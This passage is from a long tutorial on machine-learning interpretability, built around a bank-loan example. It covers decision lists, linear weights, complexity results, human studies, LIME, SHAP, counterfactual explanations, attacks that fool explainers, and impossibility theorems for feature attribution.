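Rule 3 is false when read alone, because an applicant who pays late but has a guarantor gets "repay". It applies only if she has two or more late payments and neither rule 1 nor rule 2 fires. Rule 1 doesn't change the prediction here, since it also predicts default. In general, the reader of a rule further down the list must check that no earlier rule with a different prediction fires. This is easy with four rules, but with forty, an officer may have to rule out dozens of conditions to explain a rule that has only one.

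Lists can be shorter than sets because each rule in a list applies only if no earlier rule did, so it can leave out conditions that a set would have to spell out. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with eight items that a list of the same shape as the bank's classifies perfectly. The list has a size of 7, counting one for each condition and one for each predicted class. The smallest unordered set that also classifies the items perfectly has a size of 11.

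An m-of-n rule saves even more space. "Predict default if at least 5 of these 10 warning signs are present" takes one line, and the officer only has to count. The same rule would take 252 plain rules, one for each combination of five signs. But the short form makes reasons less definite. If an applicant shows seven signs, any five are enough, so no particular sign is responsible.

### Weights in a linear model

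The same m-of-n rule is also a linear model, with a weight of 1 on each sign and a threshold of 5. Most linear models have unequal weights. Here is one that gives the same answers as the bank's network for all ten applicants in the earlier table:

score = repayments as a percentage of income + 5 × late payments

The bank predicts default if the score is above 40. Applicant 4, with repayments of 55% of income and no late payments, scores 55 + 0 = 55. Applicant 8, with 42% and two late payments, scores 42 + 10 = 52. The terms of the sum show how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The weights describe the whole model, in which one late payment counts as much as five percentage points of income spent on repayments. With a negative weight, a higher value would lower the score.

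The size of a weight depends on the unit of its feature. If the bank recorded repayments as a fraction of income instead of a percentage, the first weight would rise from 1 to 100 and every prediction would stay the same. An officer who ranked the features by weight would then reverse their order, even though only the unit had changed.

Correlated features cause a more serious problem. Suppose the bank looks at credit card balances, in hundreds of euros, and uses the balance at the end of the month and the average over the month. Its model is

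score = 5 × end balance − 4 × average balance

and it predicts default above 25. Here are four invented applicants.

| Applicant | End balance | Average balance | Score | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | repay |
| B | 20 | 21 | 16 | repay |
| C | 30 | 29 | 34 | default |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | default |

The weight of −4 describes only how the score changes when the average balance rises and the end balance stays the same. For most customers the two move together. If someone owes an extra €1,000 all month, both balances go up by 10 and the score rises by 50 − 40 = 10. In the table, the applicants with the highest average balances are the ones the bank expects to default, even though the negative weight seems to mean that they are safer.

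The sign can even flip if the bank drops a feature. A model that used only the average balance, with a weight of +1 and the same threshold, would classify all four applicants identically. In Lipton's medical example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. This is presumably because vulnerable people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill.

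The bank's model becomes readable again if someone rewrites it as

score = end balance + 4 × (end balance − average balance)

The score now adds the debt itself to a penalty for ending the month above the average. The predictions haven't changed, but both weights are positive and a reader can interpret each one on its own.

### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton argues that claims about interpretability mean little until someone fixes a definition, and distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent.

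A model is simulatable if a person can use the inputs and the model to work out the prediction by hand in reasonable time. Lipton notes that simulatability could refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction. In trees, the gap between the two grows quickly with depth. A tree of depth 10 takes at most ten checks per applicant but can have 1,024 leaves, so an officer might follow every decision and still not know the bank's overall policy.

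Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. A test like "two or more late payments" does, but a weight on an anonymous or heavily processed feature doesn't. The card-balance model is easy to simulate because it takes only two multiplications and a subtraction, but its weight of −4 is hard to interpret by itself.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Lipton says one can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, while nobody can guarantee in advance that deep learning will work on a new problem. However, the linear solution is not unique if two features are exact copies, because a learner with no further constraint can split the weight between them in infinitely many ways. McTavish and colleagues point out that most tree-learning procedures pick arbitrarily among equivalent trees.

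Lipton uses these distinctions to argue that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they stop being simulatable when they have too many features. They also often need elaborate hand-made features to match a network's accuracy, which makes them less decomposable. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs that people recognize. Lipton adds that networks learn rich internal representations, which researchers can visualize or use to find similar cases.

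The argument shows that a linear model can lose its advantages, but not that a deep network gains them. Decomposability requires interpretable parameters and calculations as well as interpretable inputs, and a network with recognizable inputs may still combine them in millions of steps that nobody can interpret. The two are closest in interpretability when the linear model is large and its features are obscure. A linear model with five familiar features is far easier to simulate than a deep network.

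### Measures of size

Researchers often use size as a stand-in for readability, since it needs no human subjects. Each of the usual measures misses something.

| Measure | What it misses |
| --- | --- |
| Depth of a tree | how many paths there are: a tree of depth 6 can have 7 leaves or 64 |
| Number of leaves | how long the paths are: with 11 leaves, the longest can have 4 tests or 10 |
| Number and length of rules | conflicts between rules, and the conditions that order adds to a late rule |
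| Non-zero weights | correlated features whose weights make sense only together |

None of them measures whether the features mean anything to the reader. Leaf counts also depend on which feature the tree tests first. The bank's formula takes five leaves if x1 comes first and four if x3 does. Yu and colleagues therefore propose measuring the explanation for each case as well as the model. For a rule set, they take the average length of the rules that fire, and if those rules conflict, they add up the averages for each predicted class. A large rule set may still give short explanations, and conflicts make an explanation longer.

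Comparing different kinds of model is harder. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues explain in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (2023) that sparsity is useful only for comparing models of the same kind, because the number of features limits the size of a linear model, while a tree can keep growing as it gets deeper. They propose "decision complexity", the minimum number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction. They count all the nodes in a tree, the features in a linear model, and the connections between units in a neural network.

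This puts every model on one scale, but the count for trees doesn't fit the definition well because one prediction uses only the nodes on a single path. A full binary tree of depth 6 has 127 nodes, so it gets the same score as a linear model with 127 features. To classify an applicant by hand, a loan officer would make six checks with the tree and 127 multiplications with the linear model.

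## Tests of the claim in complexity theory and with people

Besides measuring size, researchers have compared different kinds of models by proving how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's predictions, and by testing what people can do with the models.

### Three questions about a prediction

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed that one class of models is more interpretable than another if questions about its predictions are computationally easier to answer. They define this separately for each question. A class of models C1 is strictly more interpretable than a class C2 with respect to a question Q if Q for C1 lies in some complexity class K1, Q for C2 is hard for a class K2, and K1 is strictly contained in K2.

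They assume that every feature is 0 or 1 and that the model M returns 0 or 1. For an input x they ask:

- Smallest change: can someone flip the output by changing at most k features of x?
- Smallest sufficient reason: are there at most k features of x that guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take?
- Number of completions: if only some features have fixed values, how many ways of filling in the rest give the output 1?

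We can answer these questions by hand for the bank's formula from the previous section, which predicts default when (x1 and x2) or x3 holds. Consider the applicant with heavy debts, no late payments and a bankruptcy, so x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. Setting x3 to 0 changes her prediction to "repay", so the smallest change is one feature. Her smallest sufficient reason is the bankruptcy alone, as before. If the bank knows only that x1 = 1, three of the four combinations of x2 and x3 give a prediction of default. If all four are equally likely, the probability of that prediction is 3/4.

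Larger models make these questions harder, and how much harder depends on the kind of model.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

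"Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but most researchers believe no program can find one quickly in every case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly. #P-complete problems require counting solutions, and researchers generally believe these are harder still.

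The first two questions are easy to answer for linear models because a program can rank the features by how much each one supports the current output. To find the smallest change, it flips the highest-ranked features first until the score crosses the threshold. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it fixes the highest-ranked features first and checks whether changing the rest could still reverse the output. Ranking doesn't help with counting, which amounts to finding how many selections from a list of numbers have a sum below a limit.

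Counting is easy for a tree, because each leaf covers a separate block of inputs and a program only has to add up the block sizes. The hard problem is finding the smallest sufficient reason. The earlier procedure of dropping unnecessary tests one at a time is fast, but it may stop at a reason that isn't the shortest. If an applicant has all three problems and the program drops x3 first, it ends with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. Neither of these can be dropped, even though x3 = 1 alone would have been enough.

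So all three questions are computationally easier to answer for trees than for networks. For linear models, two are easier and the third is equally hard, though partly because it asks for an exact count. A program can approximate the count for a linear model to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, which is impossible for networks under standard assumptions. Between trees and linear models, one question is easier for each, so the theory doesn't rank them.

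This fits the usual opinion that trees and linear models are more interpretable than networks, but it doesn't support the claim that only rules, decision trees and linear models are interpretable. Barceló and colleagues proved their results on trees for a broader class, free binary decision diagrams, in which separate branches can merge. These diagrams aren't on the list, but they have the same entries in the table as trees.

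### Rules and ensembles

Rules are missing from the table. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) studied rule sets and rule lists in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* and found them harder to explain than trees. In polynomial time, a program can find a sufficient reason for a single tree from which nothing can be dropped. The same task is co-NP-hard for a rule set or list, which is roughly as hard as proving that an NP problem has no solution. Finding the smallest change is NP-hard for rules, as it is for a network.

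The difficulty comes from overlapping rules. To find out whether a tree ever predicts "repay", a program looks for a leaf with that label. But if the bank has a thousand rules that predict default and a fallback that predicts repayment, the program has to find out whether any combination of features matches none of the rules. This is easier when there are few rules, and Ordyniak and colleagues give efficient algorithms for that case. By this criterion, long rule lists are more like networks than like trees, even though rules are generally considered readable.

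People usually regard an ensemble as a black box even if they can read each of its members. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) examined what makes ensembles hard to interpret. They used the three questions above and added two: checking whether a given set of features is sufficient, and computing Shapley values, which are feature attributions that average each feature's effect over many combinations of the others. With no limit on the number of members, all five questions are hard for ensembles of trees and of linear models, even if every member is tiny.

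Limiting the number of members does help if the members are trees. For any fixed number of trees, a program can answer four of the five questions in polynomial time. The fifth, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is already hard for one tree. The running time grows roughly as m^k, where k is the number of trees and m is the largest number of leaves in any of them. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations of leaves, which a computer can check quickly. A hundred trees with four leaves each have about 10^60. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

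Checking a reason and finding the smallest change become intractable with only two linear models. Suppose one model outputs yes when a weighted sum is at least 1,000 and the other outputs yes when the same sum is at most 1,000. Both output yes only if the sum is exactly 1,000. Deciding whether any selection from a list of numbers adds up to an exact target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues use it in their proof. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is as hard with five linear models as it is for networks, and counting is hard even with one linear model.

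### Easy for a computer, easy for a person

None of these results involves a human reader. They describe how effort grows as models get larger, so they imply little about a model of a particular size. If a network computed the bank's three-feature formula, a program could answer every question about it by trying all eight possible inputs. Finding the smallest change is still in the easy class for the unreadable linear model with 10,000 features, because a computer can sort 10,000 numbers quickly.

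The theory also can't separate trees, linear models and networks by what Lipton calls simulatability, because computing one prediction takes polynomial time for all three. Some of its other distinctions don't help a person trying to understand a model. Barceló and colleagues show that, under certain restrictions and assumptions, networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36, but a 6-layer network can already have millions of weights.

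Hardness results carry over to people better than easiness results do. If no program can quickly find the shortest reason in every large tree, an officer working by hand won't manage it reliably either. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of how well a formal notion of interpretability matches folk wisdom, and don't claim to have found the right definition. Once rules are included, the match is only partial.

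### Working models out by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested the folk wisdom on people. They recruited 1,000 participants online, all with at least a high school education, and analysed responses from the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order.

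Slack and colleagues trained the models on four synthetic datasets with two to five features. The features had names like "a" and "b" so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The data were simple enough for every kind of model to reach 100% accuracy. They describe the network as having one hidden layer of three units, but their sample worksheet shows two successive groups of three.

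Participants first worked out a model's output for a given input. They saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as arithmetic worksheets with blanks to fill in. Then one feature changed slightly, and they had to give the model's output for the changed input. They could see their earlier calculations but got no blanks for new ones. Half of the correct answers to each task were "yes", so someone guessing would get one task right half the time and both right about a quarter of the time.

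| Model | First task correct | Second task correct | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The models rank in the order that folk wisdom predicts, and all the differences in the last column are statistically significant. But after Slack and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they considered, people were not significantly better with logistic regression than with the network on the first task. They were significantly better only on the second task, where their answers about the network were no better than guesses.

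The first column may mean that a small network is about as simulatable as a linear model, as Lipton suspected of compact networks. Or it may mean that anyone who follows a worksheet can multiply and add without understanding the model, in which case the task measures arithmetic. The second column favours the latter reading. Some people also took more than half an hour to simulate the network, which counts against its simulatability.

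The trees' large lead is harder to interpret because the models were also presented differently, and following a diagram is easier than multiplying decimals. Both worksheets also ended with an unnecessary step. Participants had to compute 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer yes if the result was at least 0.5, which happens exactly when the total is zero or more. Stopping at the total would have been fairer to logistic regression.

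Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed to run each model on an input, hoping that the count would predict human performance for any kind of model. In one of their trees, reaching an answer at depth 5 takes 17 operations and reaching one at depth 10 takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy fell clearly only for trees. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations. No participant saw a tree or a regression of that size, so the failure could be due to size or to the kind of model.

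The study is decent evidence that small trees and small linear models are easier to reason about than even a tiny network. It didn't test rules, and its features had no real-world meaning, so it doesn't show how well people would do with models about loans or patients.

### Tables, trees and rules

Decision tables beat trees and rules in the experiment described earlier from *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, and participants afterwards voted the tables easiest to use.

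A table, a tree and a set of plain rules can all express the same classifier, so the tables' advantage must come at least partly from their layout, which puts the same conditions in the same place for every case. This is a problem for any claim about which kinds of model are interpretable, because anyone who counts tables as rules has to explain why rules in another layout did worse.

There is less evidence comparing trees with rules. Slack and colleagues cite a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which people rated trees as more understandable than rule-based models, but a rating isn't a test of understanding. They also describe six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, in which more complex rule sets slowed people down but did not significantly reduce their accuracy. People can apparently compensate for some complexity if they have enough time, but an officer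 with a queue of applicants may not have that time.

### Whether clear models help people notice errors

A bank might want a readable model so that its staff can overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested whether readability helps people do this. The 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The model predicted a price instead of a class, but it is the same kind of weighted sum that the bank would use.

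Participants saw a model with either two or eight features. Half of each group saw the model's weights ("clear") and the other half saw only its predictions ("black box"). Every group saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

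People who saw the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow it more closely than others followed the black box, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The model predicted far too high a price for the last two apartments, which unusually had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who couldn't.

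Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overloaded with information about the weights failed to notice the strange apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated the price before they saw the model, and those with clear models then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of clear models essentially disappeared. Both results fit this explanation. A bank could likewise flag unusual applicants, whatever model it uses.

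In an unplanned analysis, participants who saw all eight of the model's weights were worse at guessing its predictions than any other group, including those who saw no weights. A linear model with eight familiar features is small by any of the usual measures, so showing people a model of a supposedly interpretable type doesn't guarantee that they can anticipate its predictions.

These results concern laypeople and apartment prices, and an experienced loan officer may notice odd cases without help. Still, the experiments show that simulating a model and catching its mistakes are separate abilities, and that a change in presentation can improve one while worsening the other.

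### Studies from 2026

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared decision trees with linear models as surrogate models for explaining neural networks. They trained small networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six features. In the cases they used, both kinds of surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time. The 340 participants predicted the network's output, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory, and later tried to change its output by altering one feature.

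Neither the tree nor the weights worked better overall. When people could see the explanation, they predicted the mushroom network's output correctly 78.7% of the time with the tree and 65.6% with the weights. For wine, people working from memory did better after learning the weights (72.3%) than the tree (63.9%). When people tried to change the network's output, the weights helped more for wine (43.6% against 26.8%), but there was no significant difference for mushrooms. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that a tree suits the mushroom data because the effects of its features are less linear, though the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller.

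Trees were much more useful when people could see them than when they had to remember them, while weights were about equally useful in both cases. A loan officer who can look at the model while working might therefore need a different model from an officer who has to remember it. Another 300 people did not reach the main tasks because they failed a short comprehension check after the tutorial. The accuracies describe only those who passed, and would presumably be lower for the general public.

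These results weaken the impression from Slack and colleagues that trees are generally easier than linear models. The earlier studies that Rawshan and colleagues reviewed also had mixed results. The comparison with networks still stands, because participants in the 2026 experiment were not asked to read the network itself.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gives a reason to distrust prediction tasks altogether. Participants saw explanations of an AI's outputs, predicted further outputs, and then tried to state the rule behind them, which depended on local peaks or troughs in the data. In the group whose explanations were always correct, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly. Only 12 of them could state the rule, while nine stated a wrong one and two said they saw no pattern. In the group whose explanations were 85% correct, 17 people stated the rule, but nine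 of them predicted less than 80% of the outputs correctly. A brief mention of "peaks" could count as stating the rule, so even fewer people may have understood it.

*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) presented models for loans and fraud in four forms: a monomial, which multiplies features together, and three simplified rules. Whichever form people saw, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction, but their preferences differed by profession. Respondents from finance and risk chose what the study calls a directional rule in 57% of their assessments, while AI researchers chose forms that award points in 72% of theirs.

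A product of features is not an if-then rule, a tree or a linear model, although taking logarithms would turn it into a sum. People found it harder than the simplified rules and seldom preferred it, but they could answer questions about it. The questions were easy, so this is modest evidence against the strong version of the claim, that only these three kinds of model are interpretable.

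## Explaining predictions from inputs and outputs alone

If a model is too large to read, the bank can still run it on altered copies of an applicant's data and build an explanation from the outputs. The explanation may be a short list of weights, a rule, a change that would reverse the decision, or a curve. These methods work with any classifier. Most explain only one prediction, which is easier because a small linear model or a single rule may match the network's predictions for similar applicants even if nothing so simple matches them for all applicants.

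### LIME

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a small linear model to the black box's answers around one input x. Write f(x) for the probability that the black box gives to a class, such as default. LIME then works like this:

1. Split x into parts that people recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make thousands of altered copies of x by removing random parts. For tables, a common version adds random noise to the numbers instead.
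3. Query the black box to get f(z) for each copy z.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from x.
5. Choose the K most useful parts and fit a linear model g to the weighted answers.

The weights of g are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the g that minimizes

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ lists the parts that the copy z still has, and L is the squared error of g, weighted by how close z is to x. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any model with more than K features, so LIME limits the number of features to K and doesn't trade sparsity for a better fit.

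The closeness weight is

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance gets 0.02. The width therefore decides how large a neighbourhood the explanation describes, and changing it can reverse the explanation. Suppose the network's default probabilities are 0.7, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 as income goes from two steps below an applicant's own to two steps above it. With a width of one step, the fitted line rises by 0.07 per step, so more income seems to hurt her. With a width of three steps, it falls by 0.05 per step. Both lines are correct fits, but she can't tell from the weight alone which neighbourhood it describes.

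Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words to classify a review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. These models are simple enough to read without LIME, so the test doesn't show how well LIME explains a large network.

They also deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then saw them again with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the change may have come from seeing the predictions again, but probably not most of it.

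LIME can fail when the parts it removes don't match what the classifier relies on. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", removing patches won't reveal that the colour matters. LIME can also fail when no linear model fits the black box well, even near x. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting the linear model also adds uncertainty.

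Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, added slight noise to 30 records from a dataset on malnutrition in Madagascar and measured how much the explanations changed. On a scale where 1 means no change, LIME scored 0.70 for a random forest and 0.74 for a neural network. SHAP, the method described next, scored 0.90 and 0.69. Some change is legitimate, since the noise can alter what the model does. Thirty records from one dataset aren't enough to show which method is steadier.

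### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. It uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Let F be the set of all features and v(S) the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The share of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

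The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The last bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all the features, so φ_i is the average change in output from adding i, taken over all orderings.

Suppose an applicant has heavy debts (x1 = 1) and late payments (x2 = 1), and a baseline applicant has neither. Unknown features take their baseline value of 0. Two rules for predicting default give the following outputs.

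| Features set to 1 | x1 and x2 | x1 or x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 0 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

There are two orders, each with probability one half. For the "and" rule, x1 changes nothing when it comes first and adds 1 when it comes second:

φ_1 = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 0.5

For the "or" rule, x1 adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second:

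φ_1 = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.5

The rules treat x1 and x2 alike, so φ_2 is also 0.5 in both cases. The linear model 0.5 × x1 + 0.5 × x2 would give the same attributions. An applicant who sees two scores of 0.5 can't work out the rule, so she can't tell whether fixing either problem would get her the loan, as under "and", or whether she would have to fix both, as under "or". *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit, that separate scores for features cannot represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

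Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values because only they meet three requirements. The features' shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, a missing feature's share must be zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that, whatever the other features are, the feature contributes at least as much as before. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to other ways of dividing a prediction into one number per feature, but the example shows how much any such division can leave out.

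The exact calculation covers every set of features, so it is usually too slow when there are many features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of these sets, using LIME's regression with different weights and no complexity penalty. With four features, it gives a weight of 0.25 to a copy that keeps one or three of them and 0.125 to a copy that keeps two. LIME would give the most weight to the copies that keep three, because they are closest to the original.

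SHAP also needs a way to fill in unknown features. Suppose a network looks only at debts, half of all applicants have heavy debts, and exactly those applicants pay late. One version of SHAP averages over applicants who share the known features. For an applicant with both problems, it gives debts and late payments 0.25 each, although the network ignores late payments. Another version treats the features as independent and correctly gives 0.5 to debts and 0 to late payments. But it has to query the network about applicants with heavy debts who always pay on time, and the bank has none. Most software uses the independent version.

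### Rules, counterfactuals and curves

Anchors explains a prediction with an if-then rule that the applicant satisfies. The user supplies the black box, the applicant and a minimum precision. Precision is the probability that another case satisfying the rule gets the same class. The algorithm looks for a rule that meets this minimum and has high coverage, the probability that a random case satisfies the rule. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi et al., 2018) describes an anchor as a rule that keeps the decision the same however the other features change. This is strictly true only at a precision of 1. At 0.95, one in twenty cases that satisfy the rule gets a different class, and the rule doesn't identify which ones.

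*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, which explains a decision with a rule and adds changes that would reverse it. LORE starts with copies of the applicant and repeatedly mixes and mutates them, keeping about 1,000 close neighbours, half of which the black box puts in the opposite class. It then trains a decision tree on the black box's answers for these neighbours. The applicant's path through the tree becomes the rule, and the paths to the other class that require the fewest changes become the counterfactuals.

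In their example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. The rule is "if age is at most 25, there is no job and the amount is above 5,000, deny". One counterfactual for approval requires an age above 25 and a smaller loan, and the other requires a job as a clerk and a car. She can't make herself older, so she can't use the first for several years. The rule may also contain unnecessary conditions, as any path through a decision tree may.

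LORE's fidelity scores can mislead too. On COMPAS, the trees scored 0.99 on the neighbours that LORE had generated to train them, but they disagreed with the black box on about 6% of the defendants whose predictions they were meant to explain. On a German credit dataset, the disagreement rate was 7.5%.

A counterfactual explanation can also stand alone. The input is a black box and a case x, and the ideal output is the nearest case with a different class:

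minimize ‖v‖ subject to class(x + v) ≠ class(x)

The answer depends on how the distance measure weighs, for example, €1,000 of extra income against one fewer late payment. Several answers may also be equally close. Under the "and" rule, either clearing the debts or avoiding late payments works, but an applicant who hears only about her debts may think she has no other option. Programs usually stop at a nearby case with a different class, without proving that nothing closer exists.

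A partial dependence plot describes the whole model. For each value of a chosen feature, a program sets the feature to that value in every record, queries the model and plots the average output. Averaging can hide an effect completely. Suppose a model predicts default when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and x2 is 1 in half of the records. The average output is 0.5 whether x1 is 0 or 1, so the plot is flat, although changing x1 would reverse every prediction. If features are correlated, the program also averages over records of people who could not exist, as the independent version of SHAP does.

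### Classifiers that fool LIME and SHAP

A dishonest lender can exploit the unrealistic queries. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminated against real people but behaved innocently when an explanation method queried them. Their classifier e combines a biased classifier f with a harmless one, ψ:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

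The experiments used three datasets, and f decided by race alone or gender alone. A random forest trained to separate real records from altered ones was used to recognize artificial queries. In the simplest version of the attack, ψ used a single harmless feature. The table shows how often e kept the sensitive feature out of first place in the explanation, and how often the version built to fool SHAP made the same decision as f.

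| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decisions as f (SHAP version) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built for LIME made the same decisions as f every time, and changing LIME's kernel width did not help expose the bias. SHAP was harder to fool. The version built for SHAP disagreed with f in up to a quarter of cases, and when ψ used two harmless features instead of one, the attack succeeded in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. SHAP's shares have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread them over several features.

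Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). The attack matters most when the lender has a motive to deceive, such as when a regulator will inspect the explanations. But a network built without intent to deceive also produces outputs for people unlike any in its training data, and LIME and SHAP use those outputs too.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. To measure this, Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods, which use the slope of the model's output. One of their six measures is the overlap between the k most important features in two explanations A and B:

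feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

For a network trained on COMPAS, the overlap between different methods' lists of top features looked fairly high, but each list held five of only seven features. Two such lists always share at least three features, so the score can't fall below 0.6. Correlations between full rankings were more informative, and for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods they were negative on several cases. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both scored patches instead of pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

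Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Take the earlier linear model, score = repayments as a percentage of income + 5 × late payments, and applicant 8, with repayments of 42% and two late payments. A method that reports slopes gives 1 for repayments and 5 for late payments, so late payments come first. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average. The averages in the table of ten applicants are 37.7% and 1.3 late payments:

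repayments: 1 × (42 − 37.7) = 4.3

late payments: 5 × (2 − 1.3) = 3.5

Repayments now rank first. The slopes show how one more unit of an input would change her score, and the SHAP values show why her score is higher than average. The bank needs to decide which of these it wants to know before it picks a method.

The practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' follow-up survey seldom chose on that basis. In 86% of responses, they relied on an arbitrary habit, such as using a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users the confusion, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

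### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution shows what would happen if a feature changed. Their results cover methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output on a baseline. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method scores each feature as if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but LIME generally doesn't.

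Suppose two models predict the risk of default from one feature, the share of income spent on debt repayments. Both give a risk of 0.1 for the baseline, an applicant with no debts, and 0.4 for an applicant who spends 50% of her income on repayments. Any complete method must give her debts a score of 0.3 in both models, because the score depends only on these two risks. But in the first model, the risk rises steadily with debt, so paying off a little would lower it. In the second, the risk climbs to 0.6 at 40% and then falls to 0.4 at 50%, so paying off a little would raise it.

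The main theorem extends this to many features. Suppose an analyst uses the attribution to guess whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Let p be her lowest probability of being right over all the models where it rises, and q the same for the models where it falls. For every complete and linear method,

p + q ≤ 1

She could reach p + q = 1 by tossing a coin. The theorem assumes that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which is true of most neural networks. It also assumes that part of the baseline lies away from the applicant. It doesn't apply if she knows the model is linear.

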